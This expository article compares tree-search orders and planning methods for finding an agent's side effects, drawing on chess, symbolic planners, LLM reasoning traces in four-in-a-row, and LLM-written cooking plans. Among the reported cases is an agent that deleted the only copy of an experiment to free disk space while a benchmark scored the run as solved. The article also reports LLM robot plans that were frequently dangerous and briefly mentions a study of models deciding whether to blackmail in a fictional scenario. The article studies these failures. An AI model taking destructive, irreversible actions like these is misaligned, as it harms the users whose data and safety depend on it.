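| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The difference halves with every level. Deeper levels also contain more positions, so they dominate the average as the tree grows evenly. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that if *c* is large enough, UCT builds its tree breadth-first, and its choice approaches a random guess even if it is given the true value of every position it visits. Their proof requires a *c* of about 8,500 for a budget of 1,000, while the chess experiments used 0.4, but Nguyen and Ramanujan also saw the problem at values far below 8,500.

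Breadth-first search is harmful here because UCT averages the results. If its values were perfect, a program could always choose correctly by looking one move ahead and taking the best position. A checker that lists every effect on a level can similarly lose the benefit of doing so if it then averages them.

Minimax with alpha-beta pruning also got worse as it searched deeper in these games when its evaluations were imperfect, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. It is unclear how often either problem occurs in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but they did not show that UCT plays chess worse with more search. They found little or no worsening with more search in an older family of artificial games.

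### Losses just past the limit

A fixed-depth search, by contrast, can miss a loss that lies one move beyond its limit. Chess programmers call this the *horizon effect*. A delaying move can make it worse by pushing a loss past the limit, so that the search treats the loss as avoided.

Ramanujan and colleagues give a chess example in which Black is in check. A two-level minimax search moves the king to the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can delay the loss for two moves by giving check with a bishop, but at best loses a queen and a rook for White's queen. An eight-level search avoids this by moving a pawn instead.

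Simulated games between players who each search only two levels also led to the right move. These games continue well beyond two levels, so a single chain of moves can reveal a distant loss that a complete shallow search misses, if the moves in it are chosen well enough. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% had at least one position where two-level and eight-level searches disagreed substantially about the value of the best move.

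In the disk-space example, a two-level list of effects would include the nightly script failing but not the manager ordering too little stock two levels later.

### When there is no opponent

Averages can hide rare harms outside games too. Suppose an agent simulates 100 outcomes of deleting the old directory. In 99 of them, the deletion goes well and scores 1. In the other, it destroys the only copy of the invoices and scores −50. The average is 0.49. If moving the files to another disk always scores 0.4, a planner that compares averages will choose deletion.

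One remedy is to score each action by the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, deletion scores −9.2 and moving the files still scores 0.4. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds this measure into Monte Carlo tree search and tests it on five tasks without an opponent, including one with a short route beside a cliff. The searches it compares have the same depth and budget.

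Searches that used averages repeatedly favored risky routes. Searches that used the new measure had better worst-case results and fewer catastrophes. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that the action with the best average was not the safest, so the results don't show how often the two differ in practice. The new measure affected which branches the search explored as well as the final scoring. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) uses the same measure to limit the expected loss in the worst cases.

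Minimax would be too cautious for most side effects. In chess, a single losing reply ruins a move because the opponent will look for it, but nobody is trying to make the nightly script fail. An agent that judged every action by its worst possible outcome might reject moving the files as well, since the second disk could break during the transfer. The agent also needs to consider how likely each harm is, which it could ignore against a perfect opponent.

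Without an opponent, further simulation may also fail to reveal a rare loss. In the small game above, UCT corrected move A's score because it kept choosing the losing reply. If chance picked among the ten replies instead, A's average would stay near 0.8 however many games the program simulated. That average would be correct, but it would not show the one-in-ten chance of losing.

The simulations can also miss rare outcomes. A harm with a 1% chance of occurring has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 independent simulations. A checker that lists the possible immediate effects one by one can include that harm regardless of its probability, if the checker's world model contains it.

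## Side effects from outcomes a planner leaves out

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, using a world model made of facts and rules. Each state is a list of the facts that are true, and the planner treats any fact not on the list as false. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and lists of the facts it adds and removes. All other facts stay the same.

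A simple version of the deletion in the disk-space example would be:

- Precondition: the agent has permission to delete the directory.
- Adds: the disk has free space.
- Removes: the invoices exist; the version history exists; the nightly script has all its input files; the desktop shortcut works.

If *s* is the current state and *a* is the action, the new state is

(*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

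The planner removes everything in Del(*a*) from the state and adds everything in Add(*a*) in one step, so it gets all four side effects together. Listing them in a different order would not produce any more side effects.

Later effects take more work to find. The sales report omits a region only after the nightly script runs, and that run is a separate action with its own preconditions and effects. Many planners would never simulate it, because they assume a world that *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) calls fully observable, deterministic and static. In such a world, the planner has access to the whole state, each action has exactly one result, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. The nightly script breaks the last assumption because it starts without the agent.

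Once there is a plan, a checker can run through it and compute every change the model contains, but none that the model lacks.

### Leaving out outcomes to save time

Many actions have several possible outcomes, and planning for all of them can take too long. A reduced model saves time by keeping only some of the outcomes. If an omitted outcome occurs, the agent has no planned action and must stop to make a new plan.

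*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies what happens when stopping is dangerous. In its example, a robot on a sidewalk has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when moving at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. If its model leaves out sliding, the robot will have to work out what to do while in the street if it slides.

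They define the negative side effects of a reduced model *M*′ as the set

NSE(*M*′) = {*s*′ | *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) > 0 and *D*(*s*′) is true and *s*′ ∉ *θ*′(*s*, *a*)}.

Here *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the full model's probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. *D*(*s*′) is true if a person has marked *s*′ as an unsafe place to stop and plan, and *θ*′(*s*, *a*) is the set of outcomes the reduced model keeps. The negative side effects are the marked states that an action can lead to but that the reduced model leaves out for that action. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of a side effect. If the robot's model includes the slide and the robot has a plan for getting off the street, sliding is not a negative side effect.

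The simplest reduced model keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The planner can still compare many plans, but it predicts only one future for each, much like the path that a single-chain search follows. If each of ten actions independently has a 90% chance of going as predicted, the whole prediction comes true only about 35% of the time. A new single-chain search of a full tree can take a different branch, but searching this model again cannot, because the model no longer contains the other branches.

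Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's solution, the 0/1 reduced model, keeps all outcomes in states with at least a 25% chance of leading to a risky state, and only the most likely outcome in other states. The program estimates these chances from thirty small samples of the problem, which it generates with random walks of limited length. The model keeps the extra outcomes in states that come before the danger because a robot already in the street has no time left to prepare.

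They tested the method on 16 problems of three types:

- An electric car decides when to charge and when to sell power back to the grid, without knowing exactly when its owner will leave. The charging data came from a university campus.
- A race car sometimes slips or accelerates by the wrong amount.
- A sailing boat has to reach its goal while the wind changes direction.

The table shows how often, on average over 100 trials, the agent reached a risky state without a planned action:

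| Problem | Likeliest outcome only | Two outcomes per action | 0/1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, four versions | 11.9–19.9 | 6.6–12.1 | 0 |
| Racetrack, Square-3 | 20.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Racetrack, Square-5 | 21.2 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| Racetrack, Ring-5 | 26.2 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Sailing, size 40, goal in the middle | 9.6 | 33.2 | 1.1 |
| Sailing, size 80, goal in the middle | 52.9 | 11.6 | 0 |

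The 0/1 model had the lowest number in 13 of the 16 problems and tied for lowest in another. The two-outcome model did better on the remaining two, both racetracks. But on two of the sailing problems, the two-outcome model did worse than the one-outcome model. So keeping more outcomes doesn't reliably help if the choice of outcomes ignores risk.

The 0/1 model's plans cost 0.3% to 17% more than the best possible plan, while the most-likely-outcome model's plans cost 9% to 88% more. Planning with the 0/1 model also took 21% to 46% less time than planning with the full model on car charging, and 72% to more than 99% less on the other problems.

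The experiment varied what the model contained, not the order of the search. The likeliest-outcome planner could find the best plan for its own model and still run into danger, because that model left out the dangerous outcome. The remedy requires a full model to supply the missing outcomes and a person to describe which states are risky. With a threshold of 25%, it can still leave out a dangerous outcome wherever the estimated risk is lower.

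### Counting the changes a plan makes

A planner can also treat side effects as something to minimize. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give a formal definition of a plan's side effects, the changes that are not part of its goal. Let *I* be the set of facts true at the start, *G* the facts in the goal and *δ*(*I*, *π*) the facts true after plan *π*. A fact *f* then gives rise to a side effect in two cases:

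- *f* becomes true without being part of the goal: *f* ∈ *δ*(*I*, *π*), *f* ∉ *I* and *f* ∉ *G*.
- *f* stops being true: *f* ∈ *I* and *f* ∉ *δ*(*I*, *π*).

This definition compares only the start with the end. If an agent moves the script's input file away and later puts it back, the move doesn't count as a side effect, even if the script needed the file in the meantime.

Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can find the plan with the fewest side effects. After reaching the goal, the planner must check off every fact that is not in the goal. Checking off an unchanged fact costs 0 and checking off a changed one costs 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the one that changes the least. The researchers fix an arbitrary order for checking the facts so that the planner doesn't have to search through many equivalent sequences. This doesn't affect which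 plan has the lowest cost, because the planner has to check every fact in any case.

A plan with fewer side effects does not always do less harm. In one test, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks a beaver and a raccoon from places they might want to reach. The truck can clean up at most three patches. A standard plan caused 17 side effects and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. The plan with the fewest side effects caused 13 but still blocked all three. When the planner minimized the number of blocked goals, its plan blocked only one. In a floor-tile problem, cutting the side effects from 6 to 2 blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open.

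To protect other agents' goals, a planner needs a list of what those goals might be, and Klassen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. Protecting those goals also slows planning. Standard planning for the truck took 0.5 seconds, while minimizing blocked goals took 38. Extra detail in the model can add time too, even if it turns out not to matter. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in a storage problem by adding irrelevant duplicates, the time to set up and find the plan with the fewest side effects rose from about 8 seconds to 213, while standard planning stayed at 0.4.

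In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) weigh the number of facts a plan changes against the plan's cost. In their example, a truck can deliver two packages by either of two plans of equal cost. One plan changes four facts. The other changes six because it also leaves the truck somewhere new. The four changes are the packages leaving their old places and arriving at their new ones, so a low count can still include changes that no plan could avoid.

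Side effects can be counted exactly, by checking every fact at the end of the plan, or approximately, by penalizing changes as they happen. In a test on 1,847 standard problems, an ordinary planner solved 948 within the limits on time and memory. It solved up to 893 with the approximate count but at most 138 with the exact one. The approximate count can penalize the agent for moving a file even if it then puts the file back. That is an error if only the final state matters, but it could be useful if the script runs in between.

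Most of the ordinary plans already made as few changes as the plans designed to limit changes. There were exceptions, such as a satellite problem in which raising the plan's cost from 9 to 12 reduced the changes from 8 to 3.

### Asking whether a harm is reachable

A planner can also look for a particular harm by treating it as the goal. If it finds a plan, the harm is reachable and the plan shows how. If it proves that no plan exists, no sequence of actions in the model leads to the harm.

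*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an approval process in which an application should never be both approved and escalated for review. The planner finds a plan that reaches that state by submitting the application, escalating it, and then approving it directly. The paper's programs then search for rule changes that would make the state unreachable.

The paper also compares search orders, although its searches look for possible repairs, not side effects. Breadth-first search tries each change to the rules on its own before trying any pair, so the first repair it finds is always one of the smallest. Depth-first search keeps adding changes before it backs up, up to a limit of 15 in its most successful version. On 90 problems with half an hour each, breadth-first search found 42 repairs and depth-first search found 43. Depth-first search took 36.4%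 less time on average, but its repairs contained 79.2% more changes.

Some repairs worked only because of how the model described the world. In a block-stacking problem, for instance, a program could disable an action by requiring a block to be on top of itself first. This made the forbidden state unreachable in the model, but the requirement would make little sense as a rule for a real robot.

### Unreached and unrepresented effects

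A proof that no plan leads to a harm holds only within the planner's model. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) therefore defines a side effect as a change in the real world, which the model may fail to predict. The model may have no fact for whether a vase is broken, or it may have that fact but also a faulty rule under which the vase can never break. A model could include the live files from the September 2026 incident but lack a rule connecting them to the junctions, and it would then show the deletion as harmless.

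Some effects are easy to leave out because they are not physical. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) is about changes in what people know or believe. If an agent moves a user's invoices to another disk, a model that tracks only files will show that the invoices still exist, but the user may not know where to find them.

An agent can also have the relevant facts and fail to identify the danger. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on symbolic planning tasks for robots. In one example, the robot has to put down a knife, and the task description places a child near the table. The language model is not given the rule that putting the knife on the table is then dangerous, but a program that checks the plan uses that rule.

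The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of 1,044 tasks, but its plans were dangerous for more than 28%. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for other models and ran the test in November 2025, so these rates may not apply to easier tasks or newer models. Still, the results show that an agent can predict where the knife will end up and make a dangerous plan anyway if it doesn't recognize the hazard.

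After an accident, a developer could test the planner by giving it the full model and making the harm its goal. If the planner finds a plan, the harm was reachable, and a larger budget or a different search order might have revealed it in time. But if the agent had used a reduced model that left out the harmful outcome, neither change could help until the developer put that outcome back. If the planner proves that the harm is unreachable, the model's rules or starting facts are wrong, since the harm did happen. If the model has no facts that can describe the harm, the developer cannot write the goal, and no search of that model could have found the harm.

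## Search trees in language models' reasoning about a board game

A language model can also supply the tree that a search program explores. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose and rate partial solutions to puzzles while a program decided which ones to continue. They used breadth-first search for a number game and a writing task and depth-first search for small crosswords, so their results don't compare the two orders. In the number game, their breadth-first search kept only the five best partial solutions at each step, which makes it a beam search. It solved 74% of the games, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote out a single line of reasoning. On the crosswords, depth-first search got 60% of the words right. A version that could not backtrack got 20%, although it was also limited to 20 steps instead of 100.

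Newer reasoning models search without an outside program. Before answering, they write a long text called a reasoning trace, where they often consider several options and what might follow from each. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned such traces into trees and tested which parts of them affected the model's choice.

### From traces to trees

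The researchers used four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably rarer in training data than chess, so a model is less likely to play it from memory.

In a tournament of 27 models, every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. A few models entered twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with full traces. These produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

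GPT-5 read each trace and recorded every move the model explicitly considered. The first level of the tree holds the model's own candidate moves, the second the opponent's replies, the third the model's answers to those replies, and so on. If the model considers a center move with two possible replies, then mentions a corner move and drops it, the tree has two moves on the first level and two on the second, both under the center move.

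To check the trees GPT-5 extracted, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the hand-made tree exactly in 75% of the traces and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. It missed about 3% of the moves on the first level and 16% of those on the fourth, but added wrong moves at similar rates, so its total for each level was nearly right. Extraction errors therefore don't explain why the trees were shallow.

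The trees show what a model considered but not whether it searched breadth-first or depth-first. A tree with six candidate moves and two replies to each looks the same whether the model listed all six moves first or dealt with each move and its replies in turn. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to record the order in which a model visits the items in its tree. Chen, Li and colleagues used a measure of tree similarity from that paper but did not analyze the order of visits.

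### Breadth, depth and winning

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more games at its high effort setting than at its medium one. More reasoning probably caused that improvement, but the setting could have changed other things about the reasoning besides the size of the tree.

Most of the trees were wide and shallow. In the traces transcribed by hand, about 70% of the moves were on the first level, 16% on the second and 14% deeper. The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 depending on the model. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated a depth of 4 to 6 moves for people by fitting a model to the moves they made. Chen, Li and colleagues warn that these methods differ. The figure for language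 models counts only the moves the models wrote down, and they may have worked out others without writing them.

The researchers then used a regression to predict each model's win rate from the breadth (the number of candidate moves on the first level) and maximum depth of its search trees. Breadth predicted the win rate (coefficient 0.075, *p* = 0.0025), but depth did not (coefficient −0.015, *p* = 0.82).

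This is weak evidence that depth is useless. The regression covered only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The *p*-value for depth implies a standard error of roughly 0.065, so the data are also consistent with a true coefficient as large as the one for breadth. The evidence for breadth is stronger, but more capable models may consider more moves and also play better for other reasons.

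### Which part of the tree predicts the move

The researchers also wrote formulas that predict a model's move from its tree. All of them use the same kind of score for a board position, which rewards pieces near the center and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts the same features for the opponent. The researchers fitted the weights of these features to each language model's choices. The formulas differ in which positions they score:

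- The full-tree formula scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works back to the candidate moves by minimax.
- The myopic formula scores the position right after each candidate move and leaves out everything below it.
- The discounted formula mixes the two.
- The baseline formula scores every legal move in the same way as the myopic one, whether or not the move is in the tree.

In the discounted formula, a position that has others below it in the tree gets the value

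*V* = (1 − *γ*)*h* + *γV*′.

Here *h* is the position's own score, *V*′ is the value of the next position that is best for whoever is about to move, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0, this is the myopic formula, and with *γ* at 1, it is the full-tree formula. Each formula then gives candidate move *i* the probability

*e*^(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*V*ⱼ),

so moves with higher values are more likely but not certain.

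Suppose a trace considers two moves and one reply to each:

| Move | Score right after the move | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

The myopic formula compares 2 with 1 and gives A a probability of 73%. The full-tree formula compares −3 with 0 and gives A a probability of 5%. The discounted formula gives A a probability above 50% only if *γ* is below 0.25. If a language model keeps choosing moves like A, it is probably not using the replies it wrote down.

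The myopic formula predicted moves better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one formula was right, it was the myopic formula 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. The best value of *γ* was close to zero for every model. Both formulas beat the baseline, so the list of candidate moves carried information about the choice. The list was most informative for models that considered few moves, since selecting those candidates largely determined their choice.

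To test the method, the researchers generated artificial choices with each formula and checked whether fitting identified the formula that had produced them, which it did for 12 of the 13 models. When they repeated the analysis with a more general set of board features, the myopic formula again fitted every model better than the full-tree formula, but *γ* rose to 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B and to 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. These models may have given later moves some weight.

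The full-tree formula may also have been at a disadvantage. If a trace gives the opponent's reply to one candidate move but not to another, the formula compares a position in which the opponent has just added a piece with one in which the opponent hasn't, which can make the first move look worse. A model is likely to write out replies to the moves it takes most seriously, so the formula could underrate the moves the model goes on to choose.

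Even a model that fits the myopic formula takes some account of the opponent, because the position right after a move still shows any line of three the opponent has already built. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's lines of three, relative to their own, won more games.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A formula can predict a model's choice without showing what caused it. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces and checked whether the models still chose the same moves. Claude Opus 4.7 first labeled every paragraph with its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the level of each move it discussed. Each of the three models then received the shortened trace as its own reasoning and had to answer without reasoning further.

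The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise have copied its answer from them. Doing only this changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. They then also deleted everything about one candidate move, which was either the one the model had chosen or the unchosen one with the largest branch, and put some of the paragraphs back. The table shows how often the move changed, with the three models in the same order in each cell:

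| Paragraphs put back | Chosen move's branch | Largest unchosen branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| First level | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| First and second level | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting the chosen branch changed the move far more often than deleting another branch did, so the reasoning affected the choice. Still, the models picked the same move in 40% to 68% of turns without the chosen branch, so the board and the rest of the trace were often enough to produce that move. Putting back the first-level paragraphs restored nearly all the original choices. Adding the second-level paragraphs lowered the rate of changed moves by only another 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

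Those small numbers are limited evidence about deep reasoning, because the second-level paragraphs were only those that discussed the opponent's replies and nothing else. The researchers never put back paragraphs that mixed levels or looked further ahead. The models usually arrived at the same move without the missing paragraphs, but those paragraphs may still have influenced the models when they first wrote them. For example, a paragraph saying that the center move looks strong names only a first-level move, so the researchers would put it back, even if the model had reached that verdict by working through the opponent's replies.

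A more direct test would delete the deeper paragraphs and let the model write the rest of its reasoning again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used this approach to study decisions such as whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. It found that models often restate a deleted idea later, so deleting it once can understate its importance. The models in the four-in-a-row experiment could not restate deleted ideas because they had to answer immediately. But *Thought Branches* also found that inserting sentences from elsewhere changed decisions less than inserting sentences the model had produced itself at that point. A trace with paragraphs cut out is also text the model would not have written, and the model may respond to it in unusual ways.

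### Candidate moves are not side effects

An agent's reasoning about a deletion could likewise include consequences that the agent doesn't use in its decision. The agent might write that the nightly script will fail and that the sales report will then omit a region, but choose deletion anyway because it frees up space. A reader of the trace could wrongly assume that the agent had weighed the faulty report against the free space. To avoid relying on the agent to weigh hazards, a separate checker could collect every hazard in the trace and reject the plan if any is serious enough.

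The result for breadth is harder to apply to side effects. Breadth in this study counts the moves a model could make, which correspond to an agent's possible actions. Listing all the immediate effects of deletion is more like listing all the opponent's replies to one move. The models seldom did that, and the hand-transcribed traces contain 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies. The study therefore can't show whether a model that lists more immediate effects of an action makes better choices.

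It is also unclear why the models made so little use of later moves. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that the models may be bad at carrying a result from deep in a long text back to the first choice, or may rely on obvious threats instead. Ignoring later moves could also be sensible if a model's predictions get less reliable with each step. The same model might then pay more attention to a distant hazard that it could predict with confidence, such as a script failing because its input file is gone.

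The study covers one game and analyzes traces from models that date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can play some strategy games almost perfectly. *GENSTRAT* (2026) solved 27 games exactly and found that 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions in them were optimal. It did not measure how far ahead the model looked, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses deep search better than the older ones did.

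### Unused steps and wider trees in other tasks

When language models solve mathematics problems, they also write steps they don't use. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in one step of a model's reasoning and measured how much this affected the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, and averaged the two effects. About 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a standard set of problems had almost no effect, as did nearly 60% of those from the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

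However, the unused steps were mixed in with the steps that mattered, and later steps had more influence on average. A late step in a calculation often leads straight to the answer, while a move deep in a game tree has to affect the choice at the top. The mathematics results therefore support the general warning about traces but not the idea that models don't use the deepest steps.

A chess study partly supports the findings on breadth. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write out trees of chess moves before answering, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. In the two training runs they examined, the trees grew wider while their maximum depth stayed about the same. The models got better at proposing moves and at choosing among them, but they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. Shen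 and colleagues did not test whether the deeper moves affected the models' choice.

Their models had learned from examples that listed each tree in depth-first order, so a tree can become broader without the model switching to breadth-first search. This is another reason not to read the four-in-a-row result as a comparison of search orders.

Looking ahead does help when a program uses the later outcomes to choose its first step. In Wang and colleagues' graph-search experiments, some first steps were traps that scored well immediately but led to poor results. Beam search chose a trap 71.9% of the time, more often than a method that just took the best-looking step (55.6%). Simulating what would follow each step reduced the rate to 23.6%. A fuller method, which repeatedly updated the value of the first step using the results of simulated paths, reduced it to 17.8%. The weakness in four-in-a-row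 may therefore come less from searching deeply than from failing to use the results.

### Search orders on the same task

Some later studies made the comparison that *Tree of Thoughts* had left out, although they searched for one correct solution instead of a full list of hazards. In *Autonomous Tree-search Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers prompted models to search breadth-first or depth-first within their own answer. Breadth-first prompts generally worked best, at a moderate cost, while depth-first prompts gave inconsistent results. The researchers noted that depth-first search has complex logic and often has to be adapted to the task, so the models may have had trouble following the instructions.

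Breadth-first search can also run out of budget before it reaches an answer. In *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025), pure breadth-first search on a set of mathematics problems left about 35.6% of reasoning paths without an answer, because it explored many directions without following any far enough.

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, compared depth-first search with beam search and a method called Levin tree search, using small language models and tight budgets. Levin tree search always continues the partial solution with the lowest value of

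*d*/*π*,

where *d* is the number of steps so far and *π* is the probability that the language model gives to that sequence of steps. If the model considers two options equally likely at every step, the search goes level by level. If it gives one option a probability of 0.95 each time, the search follows that option down many levels before trying the other. The order thus depends on how confident the model is.

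Levin tree search did better than depth-first search in 21 of 28 combinations of task and model and equally well in the other seven. The largest gap was on a set of logic problems, where Levin tree search solved 70.4% and depth-first search solved 49.0%. Pendurkar and Sharon attribute part of this to depth-first search committing to an early choice, much as it did in the model-checking experiments with the philosophers. Beam search did about as well as Levin tree search on the shortest block-stacking puzzles but fell behind on longer ones, because continuing three partial solutions at every level used up its budget.

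Most of these comparisons changed more than the search order. Depth-first search and beam search usually also had the language model rate each step, so each step counted twice toward the budget. Sorting lists of five numbers was an exception, because depth-first search used only the model's probabilities there and each step counted the same as in Levin tree search. Over 100 lists, Levin tree search led depth-first search by 3, 5 and 4 percentage points with three of the models and tied with it on the fourth.

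## Hidden hazards in language models' cooking plans

The search programs in those experiments could test whether a finished answer was right. An agent's plan is harder to test, because every action in it can succeed while the plan as a whole does harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a run much like the disk-space task, in which an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free space and the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

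Errors like this are *latent failures*, which let a plan keep running but spoil or endanger its result later. An *immediate failure* breaks the precondition of an action, so the agent finds out at once. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) counted both kinds in cooking plans that language models wrote. They also tried checking the plans in two ways, by reviewing the finished plan and by checking each action before adding it.

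### A kitchen made of rules

The kitchen is a symbolic world model with 77 actions and 262 objects. GPT-5.4 extracted them from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables and drafted their definitions, which the researchers corrected by hand. A chicken breast, for example, starts in the fridge, whole and raw. The agent can cut it, and can grab it only if its hands are empty.

The 100 tasks are recipes of 2 to 18 written steps, from yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes. An average task involves about 27 actions and 32 objects. The language model receives the goal, the objects and the rules for each action, and writes the complete plan before any of it runs. A program then checks the plan in two phases:

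1. It runs the plan one action at a time. It records an immediate failure for every precondition that does not hold, and updates the state of the kitchen after each action. It also tracks contamination, which spreads from raw meat or unwashed vegetables to a surface, and from there to the next food that touches it.
2. After the last action, it inspects the kitchen. It records a latent failure for each ingredient that is contaminated, uncooked or dirty, and for each appliance that is still on.

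In the published pseudocode, the program records a broken precondition and then carries out the action anyway. A real robot would have stopped there, so some of the latent failures occur at points it would never have reached. The four checks in the second phase also don't obviously cover a cake without baking powder, which is one of the researchers' own examples of a latent failure. A plan that leaves out a risky ingredient might therefore score better than one that handles it badly.

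### From raw chicken to salad

The main example in *SIMMER* is a plan that uses one cutting board for two foods:

| Action | Does it succeed? | Change in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Slice the raw chicken on the board | Yes | The board becomes contaminated |
| Cook the chicken | Yes | The chicken becomes safe to eat, but the board does not |
| Slice the vegetables on the same board | Yes | The vegetables become contaminated |
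| Serve the salad | Yes | Someone eats the contaminated vegetables |

Slicing chicken on a board is normal, and so is slicing vegetables on one. The hazard comes from doing both on the same board, as it did when the agent deleted both the invoices and their version history. A checker that looks only at the third action, slicing the vegetables, will miss the hazard because the chicken was sliced two actions earlier.

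Slicing the vegetables first or washing the board would prevent the harm. Slicing the vegetables first changes the order of the actions, which is separate from the order in which someone looks for their effects.

Lu and colleagues call this failure irreversible because no later action can remove the bacteria. Their program would not count the failure if the agent cooked the vegetables before serving them, but the dish would then no longer be a salad. Forgetting to salt a soup is reversible, since the agent can add the salt later.

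### How often the plans failed

Lu and colleagues tested six models in March 2026. Newer models have since replaced several of them, so the rates below are out of date as a measure of the best systems. Each number is the share of a model's 100 plans with at least one failure of that kind:

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
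| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 52% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 46% | 34% |

At best, 17% of plans were free of error. Most of the failures were immediate and had little to do with hazards. The most common kind came from failing to account for the agent's body, which can hold only one object at a time. A typical plan had the agent reach for an egg while still holding a bowl.

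The plans without an immediate failure are more informative, because they would have run to the end. For two of the best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, half of these plans had a latent failure (13 of 26 and 17 of 34). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 15 such plans, of which 4 had a latent failure, and the other three models wrote only six between them.

Contamination that spreads by contact was the most common type of latent failure. The second type was skipping a step that recipes don't spell out, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it. The third was neglecting the kitchen once the food was ready, for instance by leaving the oven on. GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures but relatively few with irreversible ones, so many of its problems were probably of the third type.

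The basic prompt included instructions to meet every precondition and achieve the goal, but none about hygiene, so it tested whether a model would account for hygiene unprompted. That seems a fair test of a household agent, since few people who ask for a chicken salad also give instructions about cutting boards.

### Reviewing the plan or checking each action

In the first remedy, *Self-Refine*, the model writes a plan, then corrects it in a second pass using a checklist. The checklist covers mistakes about the state of the kitchen, broken preconditions, food safety, appliances and missing steps. The second remedy, *counterfactual foresight*, takes one pass. Before committing to each action, the model must work out the current state, check the preconditions, predict the effects and look for hidden hazards. If it finds a problem, it revises the action. At the end, it checks that everything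 in the kitchen is left in a safe state.

The checklist lends itself to asking one question about the whole plan at a time, such as one about hand washing and then one about appliances. Foresight involves asking every question about one action before moving to the next. A model that answered every question correctly would find the same errors in either order.

Foresight and Self-Refine only loosely resemble breadth-first and depth-first search. Foresight considers all the immediate effects of an action before going further, which is a little like breadth-first search finishing a level. Self-Refine follows one chain of actions to its end and then reviews it. But a plan is a single sequence, and neither method explores a tree of effects in a fixed order.

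In each cell of this table, the first number is for the basic prompt, the second for the checklist and the third for foresight:

| Model | Plans with a latent failure | Latent failures per plan | Immediate failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56%, 14%, 17% | 1.11, 0.40, 0.34 | 1.75, 1.22, 0.47 |
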